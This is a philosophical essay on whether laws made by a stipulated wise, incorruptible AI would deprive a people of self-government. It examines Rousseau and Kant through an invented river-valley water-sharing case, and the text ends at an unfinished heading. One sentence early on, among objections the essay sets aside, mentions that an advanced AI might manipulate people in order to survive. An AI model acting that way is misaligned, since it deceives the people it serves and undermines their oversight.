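# Collective self-legislation and heteronomy under rule by a wise AI

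## The question: can correct rule still cost a people its self-government?

Collective self-legislation is the idea that a free people obeys only the laws it has made for itself. The eighteenth-century philosophers Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Immanuel Kant gave the idea its best-known forms, and people still use it to defend democracy, arguing that citizens are free because they make their own laws. Suppose an AI made a society's laws and every one of them was correct. Philosophers disagree about whether the people who obeyed those laws would lose their freedom or lose nothing worth keeping, and about how much a loss of freedom would matter.

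Some people already find the idea of such rule appealing. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 IE University survey in which 51 percent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75 percent in China, 40 percent in the United States and 31 percent in Britain. Replacing some politicians is a much smaller change than handing over all lawmaking.

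### The legislative algorithm

A thought experiment in Lovett and Zuehl's *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* (2022) puts the question most plainly. A reliable deity creates an algorithm for morally impeccable legislation. Someone enters the current social conditions, and the algorithm produces perfectly just laws. A country could then amend its constitution to replace its legislature with the algorithm. The case goes back to Zuehl's doctoral dissertation, *Collective Self-Determination* (2016), which argues that democracy is valuable partly because it gives people control over the structure of their social world.

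Lovett and Zuehl think that a society as unjust as ours has weighty reasons to adopt the algorithm, but that it would clearly lose something of democratic value by doing so. The usual complaint against dictators, that they stand above everyone else, cannot explain this loss, because under the algorithm all citizens are equally powerless. Lovett and Zuehl therefore attribute the loss to citizens' lack of influence over their government, and go on to explain self-government as joint authorship of the laws.

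Lovett and Zuehl admit that some philosophers find the case of a ruling algorithm too fantastic to judge with any confidence. They reply that it merely updates an old worry about constitutions. When a constitution puts certain rules beyond the reach of ordinary majorities, the living obey people who died long ago, and many democrats find this troubling even though the dead hold no power over anyone. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who explains the value of democracy through social equality, thinks that if this "dead hand of the past" is a problem, it is purely because of its consequences. Lovett and Zuehl respond that the algorithm's consequences are excellent by stipulation, yet we still seem to lose something when it rules.

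That answer is only as strong as the sense of loss, which is an intuition people can easily have for the wrong reason. A reader may feel uneasy because real software breaks and usually has an owner. That reader doubts the stipulation and has not yet considered what would be missing if it held.

### Four terms and a distinction

Self-legislation means living only under laws one has given oneself, alone or together with fellow citizens. Someone who resolves to stop drinking and keeps to it legislates for herself, and a people does so through a vote or an assembly. The contrasting condition is heteronomy, from the Greek words for "other" and "law", which means living under a law that comes from outside oneself. Such a law can be good or bad. A sensible bedtime is heteronomous for the child who has to keep it, and so is a tyrant's whim for his subjects.

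Epistocracy is rule by those who know best. The idea is much older than the name. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* recounts, Plato wanted philosopher-kings, on the grounds that most people lack the talent to think well about politics and that democratic politicians have to flatter them anyway. John Stuart Mill proposed a milder version in which every rational adult has at least one vote and the better educated have several. In the version at issue here, the one who knows best is a machine. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any humans, individually or collectively. (He rejects it, because he thinks it would leave a people too little chance of moral achievement of its own.)

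Instrumentalism is the view that only results can justify a form of government. An instrumentalist may be a convinced democrat because she believes that elections prevent famines and protect rights, but her support depends on that belief. Lechterman points out that once engineers had overcome the technical obstacles, a consistent instrumentalist would have to regard handing political decisions to an AI as a moral obligation.

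Her opponents hold that democracy also has intrinsic value, by which Lovett and Zuehl mean any value that does not reduce to causal effects. In their sense, a thing can have intrinsic value by being part of some larger good. Making laws together might be part of an autonomous life in the way that a violinist's line is part of a quartet's performance rather than a cause of it. They test the idea by imagining a competent and benevolent dictator who prevents famine, keeps the peace and respects everyone's rights. If his subjects are still missing out on something, then democracy must have value beyond its good effects.

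### What the wise AI is, and why

The wise AI is this dictator without the remaining practical doubts. By stipulation, it makes better political decisions than any human or group, is incorruptible, and serves the common good with no interests of its own. Lechterman's "algocrat" is similar. It reads the whole digitised record of human thought and corrects for the biases in it. It considers citizens' preferences, then uses its own judgement about justice to decide which should count. No such system exists, and the stipulations are not a forecast.

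Calling a law "correct" requires no elaborate theory of moral truth. The political philosopher David Estlund uses only a minimal sense of truth: if sex discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. Anyone who thinks some laws are better than others can accept this.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out an old argument for rule by the few. It holds that political questions have true answers, that a small elite knows them, and that those who know them should rule, so the elite should rule. Many democrats have attacked the first premise and called politics a matter of taste. Others have denied that any elite knows better than the public. They can cite the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, who proved that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and all vote sincerely and independently, the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the number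 of voters grows. Critics doubt that real electorates meet those conditions. Stipulating a wise AI that does better than any group, however large, sets this dispute aside and leaves the question of whether those who know the answers should therefore rule.

The stipulations also set aside the objections most people think of first: that AI systems absorb biases, that hackers could seize them, and that an advanced system might start to manipulate us in order to survive. These are good reasons not to put any actual machine in charge. Stipulating incorruptibility also ensures that the AI is the one ruling. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, argues that when designers or operators keep effective control of a system, they, rather than the system, hold power over the people it affects. If a company secretly steered a wise AI, the company would be the ruler.

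Instrumentalists have long valued democracy for its effects on citizens as well as for its laws. They argue that people become more active and thoughtful when decisions depend on them. An AI could make every law correctly and still leave the population passive, which an instrumentalist would have to count as a bad result. The AI could also be wise without everyone believing it is, and on Estlund's account, authority depends heavily on what people believe.

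### Being right and being in charge

An expert can advise people or claim the right to command them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on political authority, a doctor's diagnosis gives her patient a reason to believe something, which makes her a theoretical authority. Such authorities mostly give advice, which the layman may accept or reject. Governments claim authority in a stronger sense, which Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, defines as the moral power to require or forbid actions through commands. He distinguishes this from legitimacy, which means that the state may permissibly issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. For example, a state lacks authority if its tax demand creates no duty to pay, and it acts illegitimately if it wrongs people by jailing them for not paying.

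Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and he objects to it by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most citizens have never consented to their government. In an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, published as Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund asked what other principle could connect expertise to authority. One possibility is that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. On that principle, whether Catholics had a right to rule everyone else would depend only on whether Catholicism was true. Estlund finds this implausible, and no more plausible for economists than for Catholics.

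He instead requires that the claim to expertise be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, including many that are mistaken. This gives a veto to anyone who sincerely and reasonably doubts that the experts are experts, even if they are, but not to the crazy or the vicious.

Caplan objected that majorities boss people too. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he wrote that an accurate "because I know best" seemed to him a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He is right that a majority is a boss whose rule needs justification, and Estlund granted this. But the comparison misses Estlund's position. Estlund thinks democratic procedures have authority partly because they tend to get things right more often than a coin toss would, and partly because people of many outlooks can accept them, not because majorities are larger. His model is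 the jury trial, which, if properly conducted, binds the jailer even when the verdict is mistaken. A fairly debated tax law can likewise bind a citizen whom it overcharges. On Estlund's view, a correct law may also lack authority.

Estlund's objection may protect a people less well against the wise AI, because it depends on reasonable doubt about who the experts are. He conjectures that no ranking of citizens into knowers and non-knowers would escape such doubt. But an AI is not a citizen, and Lechterman supposes that nobody would doubt his algocrat's intellectual superiority. If he is right, Estlund's objection loses most of its force. Lovett and Zuehl's objection would still apply, because the loss they describe does not depend on anyone doubting the deity. Their objection also concerns what the people lose, while Estlund's concerns who has the right to rule, and a ruler might have that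 right even if the people under it lacked something valuable.

### An invented case: dividing the river

Suppose a river valley has 100 units of water to share in a dry year among its farms, towns and wetlands. Its elected assembly would give the farms 65, the towns 25 and the wetlands 10, largely because the farming districts hold most of the seats. A wise AI instead gives them 50, 30 and 20. This division is better because the wetlands refill the groundwater that the farms will need in the next drought, and the poorest streets in the towns no longer run out of water in August. It is also fairer, since the farmers are owed less than the assembly would have given them.

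The valley could give the AI any of three roles.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the people do | If they disagree with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Issues its division as law | Obey | The AI's division stands |
| Ratification | Drafts a division | Accept or reject it in a binding vote, without amending it | Last year's division stays in force |
| Advice | Publishes a division and its reasons | Decide through their assembly | The assembly's own division becomes law |

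Command does what the legislative algorithm does, on a smaller scale. If the AI only advises, it has the same standing as the doctor giving her diagnosis. Ratification falls somewhere between the two, because nothing becomes law unless the people approve it, but they write none of it and their only alternative is to keep what they had before.

Suppose that all three arrangements give the same fields the same water, split 50, 30 and 20. An instrumentalist who looks only at the water has no reason to prefer one arrangement to another, except perhaps to save the trouble of a vote. Anyone who thinks that a farmer under command has lost something that a farmer under advice still has must locate the loss in something other than the water, such as who made the law or who could have stopped it.

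Suppose that under advice the assembly listens to the AI and passes 65, 25 and 10 anyway. The valley has governed itself, and as a result some households have no water in August. The instrumentalist now clearly prefers command. A defender of self-legislation has to tell those households what they gain in return that they, and not only the farmers who won the vote, have reason to want.

Advice can also gradually become command without any change in the rules. If an assembly has adopted the AI's division every year for thirty years and no longer employs anyone who can check the figures, it keeps its full legal right to decide, but it is hard to identify anything it still decides.

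## Rousseau: why a people may not hand over its lawmaking

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau allows a people to take its laws from an adviser far wiser than itself, but not to promise the adviser its obedience. Some of his arguments for that limit depend on the faults of human rulers and fail against a wise AI, while others apply to any ruler.

### What the contract has to achieve

People who cannot survive alone have to combine their strength. But each person also relies on his own strength and liberty to stay alive, so pledging them to others is dangerous. Rousseau therefore looks for an association that protects every member with the force of all, and in which each "may still obey himself alone, and remain as free as before".

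In Rousseau's solution, each person gives himself and all his rights to the whole community. Rousseau offers two reasons why this is not surrender. The terms are the same for everyone, so nobody has an interest in making them harsh. Each member also gains the same right over every other member that he gives up over himself, and so gets back the equivalent of what he loses.

Only the first reason, that the terms are equal for everyone, applies to a wise AI, since the legislative algorithm leaves all citizens equally powerless. But a citizen who hands himself over to an AI acquires no right over it in return. Rousseau writes that a man who gives himself to all gives himself to nobody, but that man also receives a share in the power that binds his neighbours. Someone might reply that a machine is nobody too, but submitting to a machine would not give the citizen that share.

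Under Rousseau's social contract, people lose natural liberty, the freedom to take whatever they can get. They gain civil liberty, which the state protects and which is limited by the general will, the will of a people directed at its common good. Almost in passing, he adds a third kind, moral liberty. Acting on mere appetite is slavery, he writes, while "obedience to a law which we prescribe to ourselves is liberty". A wise AI could guard people's homes and savings better than any assembly does, but it could not give them moral liberty as citizens, because they would have prescribed none of the laws they obeyed.

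### Why a promise to obey dissolves a people

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that if a man can make himself a slave, a people can make itself subject to a king. Rousseau asks what the people would gain. If the answer is peace, he replies that prisoners also have peace in their dungeons, and that the Greeks in the Cyclops's cave lived quietly while they waited to be eaten. This is a good reply to Grotius, but it doesn't answer a defender of rule by a wise AI, who stipulates that the AI won't prey on its subjects.

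Rousseau has two further replies that are stronger. The first is that no father can give away his children's liberty, so every generation would have to be free to accept or reject the ruler, who would then no longer be absolute. Rousseau also holds that taking all liberty from a person's will takes all morality from his acts. This argument applies even to the kindest master, but it fits a slave better than the subject of a good legislator, because a farmer who obeys the AI's water law still decides whether to keep his promises and help his neighbours.

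The argument that bears most directly on lawmaking opens Book II. Rousseau defines sovereignty as the exercise of the general will, and concludes that a people can hand over power but not its will. He gives two distinct reasons. The first is that rulers are unreliable. A ruler's private will may agree with the general will on some point, but it tends towards partiality, and any lasting agreement would be the result of chance rather than design. This reason does not apply to a wise AI, because it serves the common good by design.

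Rousseau's other argument is that it is absurd for a will to bind itself for the future. A people can say that it now wills what a certain man wills, but it cannot say, "What he wills tomorrow, I too shall will". He concludes that a people that promises simply to obey dissolves itself, and that once it has a master there is no sovereign left.

If the citizens of the river valley read the AI's division each year and adopt it, they have willed a specific split of the water. If they instead vote once to accept whatever the AI decides from now on, they have not willed any particular split, because they do not know what the AI will decide. The farmers and townspeople remain, but they no longer decide anything as a body.

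Rousseau's account of the sovereign offers an answer to the objection that people bind their future wills whenever they sign a mortgage, yet do not cease to exist. Somebody else holds the borrower to his promise, but nobody stands above a sovereign people, which is in the position of a man making a contract with himself. So Rousseau denies that any fundamental law can bind a people, including the social contract. Either the valley can revoke its promise to the AI, in which case it has not promised simply to obey, or it cannot, in which case it has acquired a master, however wise the AI is.

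Rousseau's argument does leave a gap. The commands of rulers can pass for the general will as long as the people is free to oppose them and does not, because he takes universal silence as consent. A contented people might then live under an AI's commands and remain sovereign by saying nothing. Rousseau narrows the gap in Book III, where he demands regular assemblies that no government can cancel. Each assembly must hold separate votes on whether to keep the present form of government and whether to leave it in the hands of those now in charge. Without these assemblies, silence proves little, since usurpers can prevent people from speaking out and then benefit from their silence.

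### A law has to come from the people it binds

For Rousseau, a law exists when the whole people decrees something for the whole people. It must be general in its object, so it may create privileges but not say who enjoys them, and may establish a monarchy but not choose the king. It must also be general in its source, so whatever a single man commands on his own account is not a law, whoever he is. A wise AI's rules could be general in object and perfectly fair, but they still would not be laws, because they would not come from the whole people.

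In the same chapter, Rousseau writes that all justice comes from God, and that if we knew how to receive it from there we would need neither government nor laws. This seems to support handing over lawmaking, since the legislative algorithm, which a reliable deity created, looks very much like a way of receiving justice from God. Human laws might then be only a substitute for better information. But Rousseau adds that justice among people must also be mutual, because a just man who keeps the rules while others break them loses out. People therefore need agreements that tie rights to duties. An AI with a competent police force could make everyone keep the rules, however, so the need for mutuality alone is no reason for Rousseau to reject it. He has to rely on his claim that those who are subject to the laws ought to be their author.

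That claim rules out elected legislators as well. Rousseau argues that a will is either the same will or a different one, so nobody can will on a people's behalf. Deputies are only the people's stewards, and any law the people has not ratified in person is void. The English are wrong to think they are free, he says, except while they are electing their parliament. But the people can and should have representatives in the executive, which only applies the law.

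Rousseau lets a people entrust its government even to a hereditary king, provided it can dismiss him whenever it likes. On the same terms, an AI could run the valley's water authority under laws that the valley had passed. But Rousseau's ban on representation applies to parliaments too. If citizens of parliamentary states are already unfree between elections, they would lose very little of the freedom he has in mind if a wise AI replaced their parliament. (Estlund denies that anyone could have such freedom, on the grounds that subjection to others is unavoidable.) Anyone who wants to use the argument against the AI but not against parliaments has to relax the ban, and then explain why it should not be relaxed further to admit a machine.

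Rousseau knew he was asking a lot of citizens by requiring them to make their own laws. Greek citizens could spend their days in the public square because slaves did their work, and he doubted that citizens of a modern state could do the same unless it was very small. Machines that did the work but left lawmaking to the citizens would remove part of that difficulty.

### The lawgiver

According to Rousseau, a people always wills its own good but often fails to see what that is. He thinks a "blind multitude" therefore needs a lawgiver to draw up its system of laws, an outsider of genius who drafts its founding institutions. The task calls for a superior intelligence that sees all human passions but feels none of them, and knows our nature thoroughly without sharing it. Its own happiness would not depend on us, but it would be willing to attend to ours. Rousseau concludes that it would take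 gods to give men laws. Apart from having its own happiness, this lawgiver closely matches the wise AI.

Rousseau gives the lawgiver almost no power, and places him outside both the government and the sovereign. He argues that whoever has command over the laws must not also have command over people, or his laws would serve his passions. Lycurgus, Sparta's legendary lawgiver, resigned the throne before he gave his country laws, and many Greek cities had foreigners write theirs. Above all, Rousseau says, the person who drafts the laws has no right to enact them, and the people cannot give away that right even if they want to.

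Rousseau's model here is the decemvirs, ten Romans who drew up their city's first written code of law in the fifth century BC. They told the people that nothing the decemvirs proposed could become law without the people's consent. They are an awkward choice, because Rousseau reports later in the book that they stayed in office for a second year and tried to keep power by forbidding the people to assemble.

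Rousseau argues that the people must vote on laws even when the drafter is wise. His reasons are that only the general will can bind individuals, and that nothing can assure us that a private will agrees with it until the people have voted freely. The second reason treats the vote as a safeguard against mistakes. If we stipulate that an AI is wise, we already have a better safeguard than any vote could provide, so the first reason must justify the vote by itself.

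Of the valley's three arrangements, ratification comes nearest to the lawgiver's role. But the lawgiver works at the founding and then has no further part in the constitution, whereas the AI would produce a new draft every dry year. Rousseau would also probably regard one year's division as a matter for the government. A law in his sense might put the wetlands before new fields and leave officials to work out the units.

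Rousseau named Corsica as the one country in Europe still capable of being given laws, and hoped that some wise man would teach its people to keep the liberty they had won. In 1764 a Corsican officer, Matteo Buttafoco, gave him the chance to be a lawgiver himself by inviting him to draft a constitution for the island. Rousseau began one but never finished it, and by 1769 France had conquered Corsica.

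The lawgiver's hardest task is getting the people to vote for his laws. Rousseau thinks that ordinary people cannot follow a wise man's reasons, and that they would appreciate good laws only after living under them. The lawgiver may not use force and cannot succeed by reasoning. He therefore credits his laws to the gods, "persuading without convincing", and Rousseau says that the people then obey freely.

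This is hard to accept, and it matters for the AI. The valley's citizens might approve a draft they do not understand because the last thirty drafts turned out well. Unlike the lawgiver, the AI would not have lied to them, and their trust would rest on a real record. But they would be judging the drafter rather than the law, which is also a difficulty for modern schemes of ratification and delegation. Their vote would satisfy the rule that nothing becomes law without the people's consent, but it is much less clear that it would make them the law's authors, as the decemvirs promised the Romans.

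### The outvoted citizen

Rousseau argues that a citizen who votes against a law can still be free when he has to obey it, even if freedom means obeying one's own will. In his view, citizens vote on whether a proposal agrees with the general will, which is the constant will of every member, and not on whether they like it. Counting the votes gives the answer, so a citizen who loses was mistaken about the general will. Had he won, he would have brought about the opposite of what he really willed, and he would not have been free.

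As it stands, this argument conflicts with Rousseau's earlier claim that a people is often deceived about its own good, which means that a majority can be wrong and a lone dissenter right. He avoids the conflict by limiting the argument to cases where the majority still has the qualities of the general will. Once it loses them, he says, liberty is no longer possible, whichever side a man takes.

The valley's assembly probably fails that condition. Its farming districts voted to give the farms 65 units because they considered what would benefit farmers. Rousseau describes this fault in people who vote for the advantage of a party when the question is the advantage of the state. On his view, the defenders of the wetlands were not mistaken, and the valley did not govern itself freely merely because its own assembly made the decision. A critic of the wise AI who relies on Rousseau therefore cannot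 simply prefer whatever an elected majority does.

### Could a machine find the general will?

Rousseau's passage on voting seems to treat votes as evidence of a general will that already exists. If they are, a more accurate method of finding that will could replace them. On this reading, the general will is a fact about the common good, which a machine could discover. On the other reading, it exists only when citizens actually will it, so a machine could at most predict it.

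The Japanese philosopher Hiroki Azuma (2014) develops a version of the first reading in *General Will 2.0*. He starts from a puzzling sentence in which Rousseau contrasts the general will with the will of all, which is merely the sum of private wills. The general will is what remains after opposite private wills cancel out, and Rousseau calls it the "sum of the differences". Azuma compares the will of all to a sum of scalars, which have only size, and the general will to a sum of vectors, which also have direction. Two people who weigh 50 kilograms each weigh 100 together, but someone who moves south at 50 kilometres an hour aboard a plane moving north at 50 is standing still to an observer on the ground.

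Suppose a farming district in the valley wants to move 4 units of water from the towns to the farms, a town district wants to move 4 the other way, and each wants 2 more for the wetlands. Adding these demands as scalars gives 12 units. If they are added as vectors, the two fours cancel and only the shared wish to help the wetlands remains. Now add a second, identical farming district. The sum then favours the farms by 4 units (4 + 4 − 4), because the towns' private interest cancels only part of the farmers' private interest.

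Rousseau warned that when one association outweighs all the others, there is no longer a general will. He wanted citizens to vote without communicating, so that many small differences would cancel out. Azuma's machine would draw on records that nobody had coordinated, but farmers can all want water without coordinating, so the danger remains. A machine that sums desires therefore finds what people want on balance. The first reading needs a wise AI, which finds what is good for people in common.

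Azuma also overstates his evidence that the general will is "mathematically computable". He cites a formula by which a state of ten thousand citizens should have about a hundred governors, the square root of its population. That formula concerns the size of the government and can't be used to work out what the people want as a body. He acknowledges that his interpretation is an amateur's and that scholars more often treat the general will as an ideal than as something computable.

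Azuma does not propose that a machine should rule, either. Teraoka (2017) explains in *Towards the New Democratic Accessibility* that Azuma thinks Google's records of what people search for and write already contain their unconscious desires, including those of people who never take part in politics. Azuma wants politicians to go on deliberating, but within limits that this database sets. His prototype is the Japanese video site Niconico, where viewers' comments create a mood that the speakers have to take into account. Teraoka presents this as a supplement to deliberation, so it is closer to the valley's advice arrangement than to command.

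The economist Yusuke Narita (2022), in *Democracy in the 22nd Century*, is sure that young people will change nothing in Japan by voting, and calls for remaking the rules of politics, including elections. His *The Future of Democracy* describes a system in which fake news and polarisation have spread from the internet into election campaigns. His slogan for the alternative is that elections will become algorithms and politicians will become cats. One reader, nishio (2023), in notes also titled *Democracy in the 22nd Century*, sums up the idea as a fully automated, unconscious democracy, in which software alone gathers what the public wants. If that is right, Narita's citizens would supply data about their wants without willing any law. Rousseau could not call the output law, because the whole people would not have decreed it.

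*Rousseau's "General Will" and AI* (Tallent, 2025) supports the second reading, though its subject is existing technology controlled by a few large companies, not an incorruptible ruler. Tallent takes the general will to be a collective and sovereign expression of the common good. He argues that AI erodes it by privatising public debate, individualising people's practices, wearing down personal and collective will, and creating a risk of technological despotism. His remedies are education, platforms for public participation, and a renewed social contract in which the public takes part in choices about AI. These remedies make most sense if the general will depends on what citizens do. If it were only a fact about the common good, companies could hide it but not erode it, and people could learn it by asking a wise AI.

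Rousseau says that nothing destroys the general will. It stays constant and pure even when private interests prevail over it, and a man who sells his vote only evades the general will within him. This counts against the claim that the general will erodes. It fits the first reading, which treats the general will as a fact, because a fact would also stay constant. But it also places the general will inside each citizen, as the second reading requires.

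The lawgiver chapter suggests that each reading captures part of Rousseau's view. A matchmaker might know for certain whom a woman would be happy to marry, but she would stay single until she agreed to marry him. Likewise, an outside intelligence can discover what is good for a people, but only the people can make it law. Combining the readings in this way fits Rousseau's division of labour better than either reading alone. It also allows that a machine could discover everything about a good law except whether the people will freely adopt it, which it could only forecast.

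### Berlin's charge and "forced to be free"

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, described how an ideal of self-mastery can turn into a defence of tyranny. A thinker divides each person into an everyday self and a rational "real" self, then identifies the real self with something larger, such as a nation or a state. Whoever speaks for that larger body can then override people's actual wishes while claiming to carry out their real will. Berlin accepted that forcing people for their own good is sometimes justified, but he objected to the claim that, because they really will it, they are not being forced at all.

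On the first reading, it is easy to make this claim about rule by a wise AI. When the AI gives the farms 50 units and the farmers protest, an official can tell them that they really willed 50, since they will the common good and 50 serves it. Most despots who have talked this way were wrong or lying about the common good. By stipulation the AI is neither, so Berlin's warning about how rulers abuse the idea loses much of its force here, but his objection to the idea itself keeps its force. The farmers may have no good reason to complain about their share, but they are still under compulsion. If that compulsion is justified, it must be because the law is good or because the AI has a right to impose it, not because the farmers chose it.

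Rousseau's most notorious phrase seems to confirm the charge. He writes that the whole body of citizens shall compel anyone who refuses to obey the general will, which means that "he will be forced to be free". In context he is mainly discussing a man who wants the rights of a citizen without the duties. A farmer who votes for limits on water and then opens his sluice at night would be an example. Compelling him protects everyone, himself included, from depending on the goodwill of whoever lives upstream. He belongs to the body that compels him, and he had a vote on the law it enforces. An AI that imposed its own law would meet neither condition, so the phrase does not justify its doing so unless one first accepts that a correct law is already the people's will.

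The second reading does not completely clear Rousseau, because he still tells outvoted citizens that they consented to a law they opposed, and Berlin could object to that too. But on this reading their fellow citizens correct them, after counting their votes with everyone else's. On the first reading, the whole valley could vote for 65 units and the AI could report that everyone had really willed 50. Rousseau could not rule this out, since he accepts that a whole people can be wrong about its good. But he gives the lawgiver no power to act on such a report, and if the people vote the lawgiver's draft down, it does not become law.

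## Kant: heteronomy, the united will and the benevolent ruler

Kant built his moral theory on the idea that Rousseau called moral liberty. In his political writings, he is more favorable to a good ruler than that theory suggests. He condemns a ruler who governs as a loving father would, but he allows a monarch to make laws that the people have never voted on.

### Giving oneself the law

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant asks how a duty can bind someone regardless of what she wants. The rule "do not lie if you want to keep your good name" binds only people who care about their good name. Kant calls such rules hypothetical imperatives. A moral duty is a categorical imperative, so she must not lie even if no disgrace would follow.

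Kant argues that a law from outside cannot bind anyone unconditionally. If a law does not arise from a person's own will, she has reason to obey it only through some interest, such as fear, hope of reward or affection for the lawgiver. Only her own reason can bind her without such an interest. Autonomy is Kant's term for the will's property of being a law to itself, and heteronomy results whenever the will takes its law from anywhere else.

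For Kant, autonomy requires a person to ask whether she could will that everyone act on her principle, rather than simply do as she likes. A man who borrows money on a promise he knows he cannot keep fails this test, because if everyone who needed money did the same, nobody would believe such promises and he could not get the loan.

Suppose a farmer in the river valley finds her ditch flooding a neighbour's seedlings and mends it because the AI told her to. She has done the right thing, but her will is heteronomous if she would have left the ditch alone had the AI told her to. Another farmer mends the same kind of leak because she could not accept a rule that let everyone upstream flood everyone downstream. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard draws the same contrast between someone who pays taxes to avoid a penalty and someone who pays them because it is right. *About the Groundwork* reports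 that Korsgaard and Thomas Hill, another Kant scholar, disagree on the point, and that Kant was not clear enough to settle it.

Kant also rejects the view that morality derives from the will of a perfect God. He argues that we cannot perceive God's perfection directly, so we form our idea of it from our own concepts, chiefly moral ones. Without those, we are left with the idea of a powerful being who desires glory and takes vengeance, and nobody could build a morality on that. The valley's citizens would likewise need some grasp of justice of their own before they could see the AI's laws as just and not merely as backed by force. So the AI could not be the source of right and wrong, though it could still be better than anyone else at finding out what is right.

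Kant's argument also doesn't stop the AI from announcing and enforcing moral laws. He lets people think of God as the legislator who proclaims the moral law, while the person under the duty remains its author. The AI could proclaim "do not steal" in the same way, because that law binds people before anyone enacts it. A division of the valley's water is different, because nothing obliges the farms to stop at 50 units rather than 52 until someone enacts it. Whoever enacts the division therefore creates the obligation.

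In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that a thing with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, that a thing with dignity has no equivalent, and that autonomy is the ground of human dignity. The autonomy he describes is a moral capacity, which subjects of a wise AI would keep, as subjects of a tyrant do. They would exercise it whenever they kept a promise out of duty. A Kantian therefore needs a separate argument to show that better results could not replace a people's lawmaking.

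### From a person to a state

Under Kant's theory of law, whether an action is right doesn't depend on its motive. According to *The Science of Right*, the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. A debtor who pays only because his creditor can force him to has fully met his legal duty. So has a farmer who keeps to her 50 units for fear of a fine. The objection that the AI's subjects would obey out of fear or habit is therefore about their characters, and Kant's theory of law doesn't support it.

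Kant does carry over a concern about who may impose obligations on whom. He holds that every human being is born with one right, to be independent of other people's power to compel, as far as everyone can have the same independence. This includes a right to equality, so nobody may bind me to more than I can bind them to in return. Many scholars think this outward freedom has little to do with the autonomy of the *Groundwork*. *Two Conceptions of Freedom in Kant's Political Philosophy*, a chapter in Brecher and Hirsch's *Law and Morality in Kant's Political Theory* (2025), argues that the two are continuous. On its reading, the innate right protects people from obligations that others create by mere choice, and an obligation that someone else creates binds me only if my own reason requires me to recognise their authority.

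My reason might require me to accept a public law because honest people can disagree about what belongs to whom. In lectures from 1784, Kant imagines shooting a wild animal that runs onto someone else's land and dies there. He claims it because he shot it, and the landowner claims it because it is on his land. If either enforces his own view, he imposes his will on the other as law, so both need a public law that covers the case.

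Kant insists that this need would remain however well-disposed people were. Ripstein (2009) makes the same point in *Force and Freedom* by contrasting Kant with Hobbes and Locke, who traced the defects of life without a state to human limitations. Even if the landowner were wiser and right about the animal, he would still be a private person enforcing his own opinion. An AI that simply began issuing correct rulings would be in the same position.

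Section 46 of the *Metaphysics of Morals* argues that only the united will of the people may make laws, because laws must be unable to wrong anyone. It is always possible to wrong someone by deciding for him, but nobody can wrong himself by his own decision. Laws must therefore come from a will in which each decides the same thing for all, and all for each.

The first step looks weak against a wise AI because it establishes only that a wrong is possible, and an AI whose laws are all correct would seem never to commit one. But Kant had already made a stronger claim in *On the common saying* (1793), where he wrote that another person's will cannot decide anything for someone without injustice. This means the decision wrongs him even if it is a good one. Innate equality best explains why, since the AI binds the farmers and they have no power to bind it in return. *Independence and Kant's Positive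 Conception of Freedom*, another chapter in the Brecher and Hirsch volume, draws this conclusion about human rulers, arguing that an unelected ruler is strictly speaking a despot, however benevolent, because he alone chooses which law to impose.

In section 49, Kant says that a state has its own autonomy through its legislative, executive and judicial powers, by which it forms and maintains itself according to laws of freedom. He warns against confusing the well-being of such a state with its citizens' happiness. He admits that people might be happier under a despot, which is the point a defender of the wise AI would most like to prove. A valley that took its laws from a machine would lack this autonomy even if every citizen obeyed out of pure duty, because this autonomy depends on how the state makes its laws, not on why people obey them.

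### Fathers and guardians

Kant's most famous attack on benevolent rule is in *On the common saying*. He describes a government that treats its people as a father treats his children and decides for them how they ought to be happy. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism", even if the ruler is kind. The subjects can only wait for the ruler to judge what is good for them, and whether he cares about their happiness at all depends on his kindness.

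Kant has two reasons for rejecting rule by a benevolent ruler. People's ideas of happiness conflict and change, so happiness can't be the basis of a general law. Each person also has a right to seek happiness in her own way, provided she leaves others the same freedom. A wise AI might overcome the first problem by finding out what each citizen wants, but no amount of knowledge would entitle it to override that right. Even if it assigned a farmer the work that suited her best, it would still have made the choice for her.

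A wise AI need not act like a father, though. It could leave happiness to the citizens and make only rules that keep their choices compatible. The water law would not make it paternal either. Kant allows measures that promote prosperity, such as import restrictions, if they serve to preserve the commonwealth rather than to make people happy against their will, and refilling the groundwater before the next drought serves that purpose.

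In *A response to the question What is Enlightenment* (1784), Kant blames the subjects instead. He describes people who rely on a book for their understanding, a pastor for their conscience and a doctor for their diet. They could think for themselves but are too lazy and cowardly to try, and guardians are glad to take over. An AI that answered every question better than the person asking it would make it very convenient to leave one's thinking to a guardian.

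But people can obey a law without letting anyone think for them. Kant says that people in civil posts often have to carry out orders but must always be free to address the reading public as scholars. A valley engineer would have to open the gates for 50, 30 and 20, but could then publish an article arguing that the wetlands needed only 15. If the AI protected such articles and citizens made the effort to write and read them, the valley could be enlightened in Kant's sense without ever holding a vote.

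One of Kant's arguments for protecting public complaints would fail if the ruler were a wise AI. In *On the common saying*, he defends the freedom to publish complaints because rulers make mistakes. He writes that to suppose a ruler never did would be to suppose him divinely inspired and more than human, which is close to what we stipulate about the AI. But Kant also holds that each person needs to be convinced by reason that the coercion she lives under is lawful, and would otherwise be in contradiction with herself. The valley's engineer would have this need even if all her objections were wrong, and she could hardly satisfy it where nobody was allowed to raise them.

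### Could a people have agreed to it?

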